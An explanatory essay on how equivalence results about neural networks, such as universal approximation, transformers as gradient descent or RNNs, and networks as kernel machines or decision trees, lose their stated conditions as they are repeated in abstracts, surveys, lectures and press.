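# How equivalence results about neural network architectures lose their qualifiers in citations, surveys, talks and press

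## What an equivalence result is and how it gets repeated

An equivalence result is a theorem or experiment showing that a neural network architecture and some other method compute the same thing under stated conditions. Some of these results match a layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with a step of gradient descent, the usual procedure for training a network. Others match very wide trained networks with kernel machines, a family of predictors older than deep learning. A result's qualifiers are the words that state its conditions, such as "there exist weights", "as the width goes to infinity" or "for linear attention". They determine the result's grade, which is the strength of its claim. Repeating a result without its qualifiers is an upgrade, because it makes a stronger claim than the source supports.

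### The universal approximation theorem

The universal approximation theorem is a close relative of these results, and its history is a short example of an upgrade. It concerns a network with one hidden layer, which computes

$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j\,\sigma(y_j\cdot x+\theta_j).$$

Here $x$ is the input, a list of $n$ numbers, and $\sigma$ is a fixed S-shaped function. Each of the $N$ terms is one hidden unit with adjustable $\alpha_j$, $y_j$ and $\theta_j$. In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Cybenko (1989) proved that for any continuous function $f$ on the unit cube (inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1) and any margin $\varepsilon>0$, some sum of this form satisfies $|G(x)-f(x)|<\varepsilon$ at every point of the cube.

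The proof assumes that these sums cannot get close to every continuous function and derives a contradiction, so it doesn't provide values for the adjustable numbers. Cybenko placed no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. He wrote that he had "focused only on existence" and suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

People often repeat the theorem as "neural networks can learn anything", which drops two conditions: the function must be continuous, and the approximation holds only on a bounded region. *The algebra and the geometry aspect of Deep learning* (2025) drops the first condition in its prose, which has "every function" beside a theorem about continuous functions. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, shows why continuity matters with a function equal to 0 for inputs between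 −1 and 0, and to 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. Any continuous approximation to this function has a largest error of at least one half, however many units the network has. Omitting the continuity condition is a fairly mild error, though, because Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, covered nearly all functions of practical interest under a looser standard, which allows large errors on a set of inputs of very small probability.

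"Learn" is the more serious change, because it adds a claim about training that the theorem does not contain. The statistician Cosma Shalizi separates the steps in *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024), a page of his online Notebooks, by listing eight statements people might have in mind. Universal approximation is the second. Later ones, which each need their own argument, concern whether the right function minimises the expected error, whether the best fit to a finite sample approaches it as the sample grows, and whether any tractable algorithm finds that fit. The eighth is that gradient descent, the algorithm nearly everyone uses, does so from finite data.

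Suitable weights can exist even when training fails to find them. Course notes from the University of British Columbia cite a proof that fitting even a single ReLU unit (one that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise) is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. This is a worst-case result, and gradient descent finds good weights for many practical problems. But the evidence for its success comes from training runs and from theorems other than the existence result.

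### The networks and methods involved

A network's weights are the numbers that multiply the signals passing between its units. Training adjusts them so that the network's outputs on known examples move toward the right answers. Gradient descent does this in small steps. If $L(w)$ is the loss, a measure of the total error on the examples when the weights are $w$, one step is

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

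where the gradient $\nabla L(w)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and $\eta$ is the step size. The usual picture is a walk downhill through a landscape whose height is the loss. For a deep network the landscape has many hills and valleys, so a downhill walk need not end at the lowest point.

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each as a vector, and revises those vectors through a stack of layers. Its characteristic operation is attention. For the position it is revising, an attention layer computes a query vector $q$, and for each position $i$ that it draws on, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. All of these come from multiplying token vectors by weight matrices. Up to a scaling constant, softmax attention and linear attention return

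$$\sum_i \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j)}\,v_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i (q\cdot k_i)\,v_i .$$

The softmax version, on the left, is standard. It takes a weighted average of the values, giving the most weight to positions whose keys resemble the query. Linear attention removes the exponential and the normalisation, so the weights can be negative and need not sum to one. Many theorems about "transformers" concern linear attention because it is much easier to analyse. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, prove most of their results for a stack of linear attention layers and call that stack a transformer. A standard transformer also has feedforward layers, similar to the one-hidden-layer network above, between its attention layers.

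In-context learning is a model's use of examples in its input to perform a task without changing its weights. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with an untranslated word, a language model will usually supply the translation. Theorists study a simpler task. The prompt contains pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ with $y_i=w_\star\cdot x_i$, where the hidden vector $w_\star$ is new for each prompt, and the model must predict the missing value for a further input $x_{n+1}$. "Learning" in this literature can therefore mean either training, which sets the weights, or whatever a network with fixed weights does with the examples in a prompt. Earlier work had shown that a transformer with suitably chosen weights can carry out gradient descent on such a prompt. Ahn and colleagues treat whether training leads to those weights as a separate question, which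 they set out to answer for their simplified architecture. The claim that networks "can learn anything" overlooks the same distinction, since Cybenko's theorem shows that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them.

A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input $x$ with the training examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

$$f(x)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,K(x,x_i).$$

The kernel $K$ is a fixed measure of similarity, and training sets the coefficients $a_i$ and the constant $b$, which do not depend on the new input. The method grew out of classifiers that use a straight line to separate two groups of points, such as cats and dogs plotted by snout and ear size. When no line separates the groups, mapping the points into a space of more dimensions may allow a flat boundary to separate them. The kernel gives the inner product of two points in the larger space without computing their coordinates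 there. For example, for points in the plane, $K(u,v)=(u\cdot v)^2$ equals the ordinary inner product of $(u_1^2,\sqrt2\,u_1u_2,u_2^2)$ and $(v_1^2,\sqrt2\,v_1v_2,v_2^2)$. Support vector machines, the best-known kernel machines, dominated machine learning until deep networks overtook them around 2012.

A Hopfield network, after the physicist John Hopfield's model of 1982, is a memory that recovers a whole stored pattern from a damaged copy. In the original version each unit $s_i$ is either +1 or −1, and the state of the network has an energy

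$$E(s)=-\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,s_i s_j .$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ is large when units $i$ and $j$ agree in most of the stored patterns. Retrieval starts from the damaged copy and flips one unit at a time whenever the flip lowers the energy. If the network does not store too many patterns, retrieval usually settles on the one nearest to the damaged copy. Modern Hopfield networks, which date from 2016 to 2020, use other energy functions that let them store many more patterns. The continuous version retrieves patterns with a softmax update, which is why it is compared with attention.

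Attention compares a query with keys and adds up values according to how well each key matches. A kernel machine does something similar with training examples, and a Hopfield network does so with stored patterns. One step of gradient descent on a linear regression, starting from zero weights, also gives a prediction of this form. Because the formulas are so similar, a modest change is often enough to make two of them agree, and how much the agreement matters depends on what was changed.

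### Why researchers look for equivalences

Equivalence with an older method is attractive because researchers can use that method's theory. Nobody can write down a general formula for what a deep network will predict after training, so one has to run it. Kernel machines have such formulas, along with decades of results on when their predictions are reliable. Quanta Magazine's *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery* reported in 2021 on researchers who hoped to use this theory. Mikhail Belkin of the University of California, San Diego, compared a neural network to a Rube Goldberg machine, in which it is hard to know which part matters. He said that reducing networks to kernel methods helps "isolate the engine of what's going on".

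Simon Du of the University of Washington pointed to a more specific gain, a guarantee that gradient descent will bring an infinitely wide network with suitable random starting weights to the lowest possible loss. Such an idealised network behaves like a kernel machine throughout training, and a kernel machine's loss landscape is a simple bowl, so gradient descent reaches the bottom. No existing theory guaranteed the same for a practical deep network.

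The guarantee carries over only as far as the equivalence does. The argument depends on each individual weight barely moving during training, but a practical network has finite width and its weights can change a great deal. Chiyuan Zhang, then at Google, told the magazine that "some dots" still needed connecting. An engineer who hears that neural networks are kernel machines, with no mention of infinite width, would reasonably expect the guarantee to hold for the network they are using. Explanations are limited in the same way. If a language model performed gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, we could use what is known about gradient descent to help predict where the model fails. We can predict very little about the model in use from the fact that a transformer with different weights could do this.

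### The usual route of a claim

A claim typically starts as a theorem, then appears in the paper's abstract and title, in citations in other papers, in surveys and textbooks, in lectures, and finally in press and popular accounts. Some claims skip some of these stages, and a qualifier can be dropped at any stage or restored at a later one. The repetitions of the universal approximation theorem below, like the cases in the later sections, were deliberately chosen to show how qualifiers are lost. They do not measure how often this happens, which would require systematic samples of citations.

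The original authors are the first to restate a result, in their own titles and abstracts. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White wrote in their abstract that the approximation holds "provided sufficiently many hidden units are available", and in their title that networks "are universal approximators". Leshno and Schocken (1991) refer to "any continuous function" in the abstract of *Multilayer Feedforward Networks with Non-Polynomial Activation Functions Can Approximate Any Function*, and state in the text that the paper "does not concern learning".

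The training claim appears at this stage too. Hornik's 1991 paper contains theorems only about approximation, but he writes in the abstract that continuous mappings "can be learned uniformly over compact input sets" and refers in the introduction to "universal learning machines". He seems to have used "learned" as a loose synonym for "approximated", since he also remarks that with a constant activation function "only constant mappings can be learned". A specialist would take the meaning from the theorems, but someone who reads only the abstract can't tell that "learned" doesn't refer to training. Careless popularisers are therefore not the only source of the training claim.

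Results next lose qualifiers in the sentences that cite them, starting with small words. Hornik and colleagues had written that networks can approximate "virtually any function of interest", given enough hidden units. Two years later, Leshno and Schocken summarised this as "any function of interest" and did not mention the number of units. They had read the literature carefully, and their next page reproduces Hornik's 1991 theorems with every condition.

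Surveys and textbooks differ in which qualifiers they keep. A review of medical imaging, *Known Operator Learning and Hybrid Machine Learning in Medical Imaging* (2021), keeps "continuous" and "compact" but says a one-layer network is "able to learn" any such function. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) is less precise about which functions qualify but warns that finding the parameters "is not trivial". *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the theorem with all its conditions. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) cautions that "actually learning that function is the hard part", but its next paragraph assumes that a one-hidden-layer network "can learn any function".

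In lectures, qualifiers are often lost when a theorem is restated in plain language. A slide from *Universal Approximation Theorem (Intuitive)* (2025), part of the university course CS5720, states the theorem correctly and then says in "plain English" that networks "can learn to mimic ANY continuous function". Other lecturers keep the distinction between representing a function and learning it. A slide in Marcus Hutter's DeepMind talk *Universality of Neural Networks* says that representation is "necessary but not sufficient for learnability". *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning* (2024) adds, right after the theorem, that the existence of good parameters "doesn't imply that we can find it".

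Popular accounts can strengthen a claim even when the qualifier is in plain view. Towards Data Science's *Can neural networks solve any problem?* opens by quoting the textbook author Ian Goodfellow, including his caution that the network "may fail to learn and generalize correctly", but concludes that a neural network "can, in theory, solve any problem". The channel Emergent Garden published a video called *Why Neural Networks can learn (almost) anything* (2022). Its description, which Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *why neural networks can learn almost anything* (2022), links the word "Proof" to the 1989 paper by Hornik and colleagues. The "almost" in the title limits which functions qualify but leaves "learn" unqualified. Press coverage is not always less careful than its sources. Quanta's article on kernels includes the word "idealized" in its opening paragraphs and quotes the doubters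 at some length.

Claims also return to academic argument as premises. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a paper sceptical of machine intelligence, attributes to its opponents the argument that intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, so a large enough network can represent it. It grants that representational capacity is not the obstacle, but replies that the theorem does not show that "the right function can be learned or even specified".

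## The grades of equivalence claim and what each one supports

A network with two weights is enough to separate "can implement" from "implements". Take

$$f(x)=a\,x+b\,\mathrm{relu}(x),$$

where $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ equals $x$ for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. With $a=-1$ and $b=2$ the network computes the absolute value $|x|$ exactly, since a positive $x$ gives $-x+2x=x$ and a negative $x$ gives $-x$.

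Suppose we train this network to compute $|x|$ but show it only positive inputs, starting gradient descent from $a=b=0$. On a positive input the output is $(a+b)x$, so the squared error depends only on the sum $a+b$. Each step therefore changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, and training ends at $a=b=0.5$. The trained network is right on every positive input, but at $x=-2$ it returns −1 instead of 2.

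More positive examples would not help, because every pair of weights with $a+b=1$ fits them without error, and −1 and 2 are just one such pair. The pair that training reaches depends on the starting weights. From $a=0$ and $b=3$, the same procedure on the same data ends at −1 and 2. Adding a single negative example to the training set would also lead training to that pair, because it forces $a$ to be −1. Although the architecture can compute $|x|$, this trained network does not, and nobody could discover that from its behaviour on the training data.

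### The grades and their logical forms

Equivalence results come in at least seven grades. In the table, $T_W(x)$ is the output of an architecture with weights $W$ on input $x$, and $M$ is the method the architecture is compared with.

| Grade | Logical form | What would support a stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identity, standard architecture | For every $W$ and $x$, $T_W(x)=M_W(x)$, where $W$ fixes the settings of the method | Evidence that $M_W$ is the method people have in mind, and a way to compute it separately |
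| Restricted identity | The same, but only for a modified or isolated part of the architecture | Evidence that restoring the missing parts changes little |
| Existence | There is a $W$ such that $T_W(x)=M(x)$ for every $x$ | Evidence that training reaches such a $W$ |
| Asymptotic | For any tolerance there is a size beyond which $T$ and $M$ differ by less than that tolerance | An error bound with known constants, or a measurement at the size in question |
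| Approximate, with a stated bound | At size $N$, $T$ and $M$ differ by at most $B(N)$, which one can calculate | A bound small enough to matter at sizes in use |
| Learned | Training on a constructed task ends at a $W$ with $T_W=M$ | The same test on a model trained on ordinary text |
| Present in a pretrained language model | $T_W=M$ for the $W$ that training on text produced | The same test on other models and tasks, and evidence about the intermediate steps |

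A single result can combine these forms. Cybenko's theorem is an existence result with an asymptotic part, because for each error tolerance there is some network size, and some choice of weights at that size, that meets it.

A restricted identity lets us use everything we know about the method, but only for the restricted system. Ahn and colleagues prove one for a stack of linear attention layers with a prescribed pattern of zeros in its weight matrices. On a regression prompt, each layer carries out exactly one step of

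$$w_{\ell+1}=w_\ell-A_\ell\,\nabla R(w_\ell),$$

where $R$ is the squared error on the examples in the prompt and the matrix $A_\ell$ comes from the layer's weights. This is preconditioned gradient descent, in which $A_\ell$ rescales the gradient so that steps can be longer in some directions than in others. Extending the result to a standard transformer would require showing that softmax makes little difference. There is some evidence against this, since Ahn and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which softmax generally made predictions on this task worse.

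An existence result is most useful against a claim of impossibility. If someone argues that a transformer could never carry out gradient descent on its prompt, one set of weights that does so disproves the claim. Whether training finds those weights can depend on details as small as the starting point or a single training example, as it did in the two-weight network.

"Learned" covers several claims of different strength. For one layer of linear attention, Ahn and colleagues prove that the weights with the lowest expected error carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent. They credit Zhang and others with a separate proof that training reaches those weights. For deeper stacks, they prove only that some weights of the predicted form bring the gradient arbitrarily close to zero. Training might settle there, but better weights might exist elsewhere. When they trained three-layer stacks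 on problems with five input dimensions, the weights approached the predicted form in every experiment. The $A_\ell$ in these trained stacks depended on the distribution of the inputs, so the stacks had not learned plain gradient descent, and "Transformers learn gradient descent" is slightly wrong even for the system in which the result holds.

None of this is evidence about a language model trained on text rather than on regression problems. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) distinguish the hypothesis that suitable weights exist for a given task from the hypothesis that any weights produced by pretraining are suitable for any task.

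### Why a limit gives no information about a given size

An asymptotic result describes the limit of an infinite sequence of networks, so changing the first ten billion networks in the sequence would not affect it. Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, illustrates this with an estimator that returns 42 whenever there are fewer than $10^{10}$ data points and otherwise agrees with the standard method. The two are asymptotically equivalent, but Geyer's estimator is useless on every dataset most statisticians will ever see. Geyer quotes the statistician Lucien Le Cam, who wrote that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content" about any particular sample size. A theorem that networks approach a kernel machine as their width goes to infinity is likewise compatible with any behaviour in a network with 4,096 units per layer.

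A rate helps only if we know the constants. Suppose the error is at most $C/\sqrt N$. At $N=10{,}000$ the bound is $C/100$, which is reassuring if $C$ is 1 and worthless if $C$ is 10,000. Theorems often state the rate but leave $C$ unspecified, so the result is still asymptotic in practice. Even explicit constants may not be enough, since Le Cam found that the bounds he could obtain were often too crude to use.

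Geyer concludes that asymptotic theory is a heuristic, and that the way to find out whether it works in a particular case is to simulate that case. He reports a genetics example in which the large-sample approximation needed a correction for bias with 500 individuals but not with 2,000. Neither number had been derived from a theorem in advance. For a neural network, the corresponding check is to train one at the size of interest and compare its predictions with those of the limiting method. This takes computation and covers only the networks and inputs tested, but it provides evidence about networks of the relevant size.

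### Why the grades do not form a ladder

Some grades of equivalence claim imply weaker ones when everything else stays the same, though not every grade implies all the weaker ones. If training finds suitable weights, suitable weights exist. If an error bound shrinks to zero as the network grows, the asymptotic statement follows. An identity that holds for all weights also holds for the weights in any trained model.

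Two equivalence claims usually differ in more than one way. They can vary in the weights, sizes, architecture and data they cover, and in whether they concern outputs or the steps that lead to them. One claim is clearly stronger than another only if it is at least as strong on all five, so some pairs cannot be ranked. Ahn and colleagues' single-layer result concerns the weights that minimise the training loss, but it requires linear attention. An existence proof for softmax attention would cover the standard operation but would not show whether training finds the weights. Neither result implies the other, and combining them would not establish what a trained softmax model does.

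Results on constructed tasks and results on pretrained language models are also hard to rank. A small transformer trained on regression might learn gradient descent while a language model handles the same prompt in another way, and the reverse is possible too. So a restatement can be accurate on most dimensions and still claim more than the original result. "Transformers trained on linear regression learn preconditioned gradient descent" states the data, training and algorithm correctly, but it extends the theorem from linear attention to transformers in general.

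The data dimension is the easiest to overlook, because it often appears only once, in a theorem's set-up. The trained two-weight network equals $|x|$ for positive inputs, but the statement becomes false if someone drops "for positive inputs".

### Outputs and procedures

Agreement on every possible input still leaves open how a network gets its answers. The philosopher David Buller discusses an example in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. The first five answers suggest that it simply repeats its input, and the sixth rules that out. One remaining hypothesis is that it calculates

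$$(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)+n.$$

Buller calls procedures weakly equivalent if they have the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if, in addition, their intermediate states correspond one to one and occur in the same order. Two procedures that differ only in that one finishes by adding $n$ and the other by adding $2n-n$ give the same output for every input. They are only weakly equivalent, because the second passes through an extra step.

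Researchers often draw a similar distinction using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies to transformers. Marr distinguished the function a system computes, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Output equivalence is a claim at the first level, and procedural equivalence is a claim at the second. Confusing the levels can lead people to argue when they don't actually disagree. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion over whether different networks learn the same solution to comparisons across levels. According to the paper, networks with different circuits for modular addition (addition on a clock face) share a more abstract solution.

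*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that, without further interpretation, a trained network's algorithm at the second level is just the network's sequence of multiplications and additions. Claiming that this sequence amounts to gradient descent requires matching parts of it with parts of gradient descent.

Intervening on the intermediate values is the usual way to test such a match. The formulas $-x+2\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(x)+\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ both equal $|x|$ for every input. But if we take $x=3$ and force $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ to be 0, the first returns −3 and the second returns 0. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this idea precise. They require a map $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ from interventions on one to interventions on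 the other, such that

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ in the permitted set. Here $\mathcal L_i$ is the network after intervention $i$, and $\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding one. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

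One example is a thirteen-unit network that implements a small circuit. The circuit checks whether two bits match, whether two other bits match, and whether those two answers agree. A pair of hidden units represents the first check. If we overwrite that pair with the values it takes for two mismatched bits, the network's output has to change exactly as the circuit's output changes when we set its first check to "no match".

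This test is demanding, but how much a match shows depends on which maps we allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, under fairly weak assumptions, that any network matches any algorithm if the maps are unrestricted. It also reports perfect matches in language models with random weights, on a task of identifying which of two named people receives something. Those models could not do the task, so the flexible map must have supplied the algorithm. Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids the problem, but it requires assuming that networks encode information linearly. It seems reasonable to ask anyone who reports a procedural match to state the permitted maps and to run the same test on an untrained network. There is no settled standard, however. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the researchers who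 reverse-engineer networks do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

### How a model might work and how it does

Philosophers of science have terms for the difference between "can implement" and "implements". In *When mechanistic models explain*, Carl Craver defines a how-possibly model as a description of parts and activities that might produce a phenomenon, and a how-actually model as a description of the ones that do. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can reproduce human skill at multiplication, but most people do not multiply that way. Craver places how-plausibly models between these two kinds because they fit what we already know about the parts.

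An existence result gives a how-possibly explanation of in-context learning in language models. A result about small transformers trained on regression may make that explanation more plausible, depending on how similar we think the small models are to language models. A how-actually explanation requires evidence from the language model itself, including evidence about its intermediate steps.

How-possibly explanations have value, but they can be too easy to produce. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*, notes that if we treat an explanation as possible whenever we can't rule it out, then the less we know, the more explanations become possible. A construction of explicit weights meets a higher standard because it demonstrates a capability. But transformers have so many capabilities that Ahn and colleagues call them "universal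 machines to implement algorithms". Buller counts data as relevant only if they favour one theory over a competitor. By that standard, an existence proof for gradient descent is weak evidence about what a language model does, because a rival algorithm may well have an existence proof too.

### Exact identities that explain little

An exact identity for the standard architecture, true for all weights, might seem to avoid these difficulties. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove one for a transformer block, which consists of attention followed by a feedforward network. Let $A(C,x)$ be the attention output for a query $x$ when the context $C$ is present, $A(x)$ the output without the context, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the feedforward network. Removing the context and changing $W$ by

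$$\Delta W=\frac{W\,\bigl(A(C,x)-A(x)\bigr)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}$$

leaves the block's output unchanged, provided that $A(x)$ is not zero. This is easy to check. Multiplying $W+\Delta W$ by $A(x)$ gives $W A(C,x)$, exactly what the feedforward network would have received with the context in place. On this basis the abstract describes the block as implicitly modifying its own weights according to the context.

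The idea is simple with single numbers. Suppose $W$ is 5 and removing the context reduces the attention output from 6 to 2. Raising $W$ to 15 restores the product of 30, but we need to know the 6 to find the 15. In the same way, computing $\Delta W$ requires $A(C,x)$, so we must first run attention on the full context. The path kernel, which appears in a well-known claim about trained networks and kernel machines, has a similar problem because computing it requires the network's training history.

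The identity also holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network, so it can't explain why trained models learn from examples in their prompts and untrained ones don't. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalent computation "is never performed on the hardware", and they distinguish their approach from work on a network's actual mechanisms.

Dherin and colleagues also show that adding context tokens one at a time produces a series of weight changes that has the form of gradient descent. They explain that the form alone means little, because any sequence of changes $W_{i+1}=W_i+G_i$ has it. If we define the loss $L_i(W)=-\mathrm{trace}(G_i^{\top}W)/h$, each change is a gradient step of size $h$ on that loss. Saying that something performs gradient descent is therefore informative only if we fix the loss beforehand. They do recover an ordinary least-squares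 loss, but for linear attention and specially chosen weights. That is an existence result, and it covers a narrower range of architectures and weights than the general identity, but it is more informative about gradient descent.

Later papers have extended the identity to more realistic architectures. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers every position in the sequence, later blocks and layer normalisation, and *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) covers the block used in Google's Gemma models. Both papers strengthen the claim by covering more architectures, but the identity still requires $A(C,x)$. The weight change also depends on the query, so it must be recomputed for each new token the model generates, whereas ordinary fine-tuning produces a single set of weights that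 is used for all inputs.

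## Titles that say one architecture is another

Many people see only a paper's title, in a reference list, a search result or a slide. An identity title has the form "X are Y" but omits the conditions under which the result holds. "Transformers are RNNs" is a good example to work through because the mathematics takes only a few lines and we can quantify the missing condition.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time. At each step it updates its state, a fixed-size summary of everything it has read, and computes an output from it. A standard transformer keeps the key and value of every earlier token and uses all of them at each step. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that changing the attention formula removes this difference.

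### Deriving the recurrence

Consider a model that generates a sequence, so that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Researchers call this restriction causal masking. With it, the softmax attention formula given earlier becomes, at position $t$,

$$o_t=\frac{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i)\,v_i}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i)} .$$

Katharopoulos and colleagues replace $\exp(q_t\cdot k_i)$ with $\phi(q_t)\cdot\phi(k_i)$, where the feature map $\phi$ is a fixed function that turns one vector into another, possibly longer, vector. Since $\phi(q_t)$ is the same in every term, we can move it outside both sums:

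$$o_t^\top=\frac{\phi(q_t)^\top\sum_{i\le t}\phi(k_i)\,v_i^\top}{\phi(q_t)^\top\sum_{i\le t}\phi(k_i)} .$$

This is the distributive law. Suppose $\phi(x)=x$, the query is 3, the keys are 1 and 2, and the values are 10 and 40. The numerator is $3\cdot1\cdot10+3\cdot2\cdot40=270$, which is also $3\cdot(10+80)$. Once the model has stored the sum in brackets, 90, it no longer needs the separate keys and values. This doesn't work with the exponential, because $\exp(qk)$ does not split into one factor for the query and another for the key.

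Neither sum now involves the query, so the model can keep both as running totals:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)\,v_t^\top,\qquad z_t=z_{t-1}+\phi(k_t),\qquad o_t^\top=\frac{\phi(q_t)^\top S_t}{\phi(q_t)^\top z_t}.$$

That is an RNN whose state consists of $S_t$ and the normaliser $z_t$. The equality is exact for any weights, but only for attention that uses a feature map, so it is a restricted identity. Setting $\phi(x)=x$ and dropping the denominator gives the simpler linear attention described earlier.

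If keys and values have 64 numbers each and $\phi$ preserves their length, the state holds 4,160 numbers in memory, however long the sequence becomes. Softmax attention stores 128 numbers for every token, or 1.28 million after 10,000 tokens. Katharopoulos and colleagues report predictions up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences, with performance similar to a standard transformer's on image generation and speech recognition.

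### What the title omits

To fit softmax attention into this scheme, we would need a feature map with $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)=\exp(q\cdot k)$. We can look for one by expanding the exponential:

$$\exp(q\cdot k)=1+q\cdot k+\frac{(q\cdot k)^2}{2}+\frac{(q\cdot k)^3}{6}+\cdots$$

Each term is an inner product of features. For 64-dimensional keys, the constant needs one feature, $q\cdot k$ needs 64, and the squared term needs 2,080, one for each distinct product of two coordinates. Stopping there gives 2,145 features. The cubic term would add another 45,760, and the series never ends, so an exact feature map has infinitely many dimensions.

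Stopping early makes the approximation less accurate. For a score of 1, the second-order approximation gives $1+1+0.5=2.5$, close to the true value of 2.72. But for a score of −3 it gives $1-3+4.5$, which is also 2.5. The approximation therefore weights a poor match and a good match equally, whereas softmax gives the good match about 55 times as much weight. The memory advantage also shrinks, because a state built on 2,145 features takes up as much room as the keys and values of about 1,090 tokens. On shorter sequences, the recurrence would need more memory than ordinary attention.

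In their experiments, Katharopoulos and colleagues train new models with a feature map that adds 1 to each positive coordinate and exponentiates the others, so the vectors keep the same number of coordinates. They do not try to approximate softmax. Their practical result is a new architecture that performed comparably on the tasks they tried, not a way to run an existing softmax transformer as a small RNN.

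"Transformers are RNNs" mostly makes clear that its result is about transformers with linear attention. The subtitle is "Fast Autoregressive Transformers with Linear Attention", the abstract refers to "our linear transformers", and the text calls an exact linearisation of softmax attention "infeasible". The paper also says that "every transformer can be seen as a recurrent neural network", and that its formulation can represent any transformer, "in theory even the ones using softmax attention". This is defensible if the RNN's state may be infinite. But RNNs are efficient to run because their state has a fixed, finite size, and the speed-up in the abstract depends on this.

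The omission could lead someone who took the title literally to expect a standard transformer to lose early details of a long document for the same reason an RNN does. An RNN has to compress the document into a fixed number of values, so it is likely to overwrite some of those details. A standard transformer may also fail to use an early detail, but the key and value for that token are still in memory.

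### From RNNs to state-space models

Four years later, Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, extended the result and copied the form of its title. A state-space model, or SSM, is a kind of RNN whose state changes linearly. In the version closest to attention, with a single number $x_t$ as the input at each step, the update is

$$h_t=a_t\,h_{t-1}+B_t\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t\cdot h_t,$$

where $h_t$ is the state, $a_t$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $B_t$ and $C_t$ are vectors. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly, from an initial state of zero, gives

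$$y_t=\sum_{j\le t}(a_t a_{t-1}\cdots a_{j+1})\,(C_t\cdot B_j)\,x_j .$$

If we read $C_t$ as a query, $B_j$ as a key and $x_j$ as a value, this is linear attention with an extra factor that reduces the weight of older inputs. If every $a_t$ were 0.9, an input from 50 steps back would keep about half a percent of its original weight. If every $a_t$ is 1, the factor is also 1 and the formula is exactly linear attention.

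The title "Transformers are SSMs" leaves out that the attention has no softmax and that the SSM is a special case that multiplies the whole state by one number. The earlier Mamba model could use a different number for each coordinate. Dao and Gu write that their changes slightly reduce the model's expressive power in exchange for faster training. They also prove a broader result, that any kernel attention method with a fast recurrent form must be an SSM, but it doesn't cover softmax attention either. The connection still led to an algorithm that ran two to eight times faster than Mamba's.

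Dao and Gu give the condition in their abstract, which refers to "variants of attention", and in a footnote, where they write that the connections "only relate to certain flavors of attention". In the same footnote they call their title an homage to Katharopoulos and colleagues, who "first showed that 'Transformers are RNNs'". In the main text they accurately describe the earlier result as an equivalence between kernelised attention and "a particular linear recurrence". The paper therefore repeats the 2020 claim both with and without its qualifier. The quotation marks in the footnote show that the phrase is a title, but only a reader who already knows the result could tell that it is too broad.

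### Neural networks as decision trees

A decision tree computes its output through a series of yes-or-no tests. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows that a network built from ReLU units can be rewritten exactly as such a tree. For example, the network $f(x)=a\,x+b\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$ becomes a tree that tests whether $x$ is positive and returns $(a+b)x$ if it is and $ax$ if not. In a larger network, every ReLU unit adds a test of this kind, and once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear function of its input.

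The identity is exact, covers all weights and applies to networks that people use. In the abstract of the first version, Aytekin concluded that neural networks are "interpretable by design" and that the equivalence makes the black-box view "obsolete". This conclusion does not follow. We find ordinary decision trees easy to interpret because they test a few features one at a time, such as whether a patient is over 60, and end in a fixed answer. Aytekin's trees test weighted sums of many inputs, and each path ends in a linear function.

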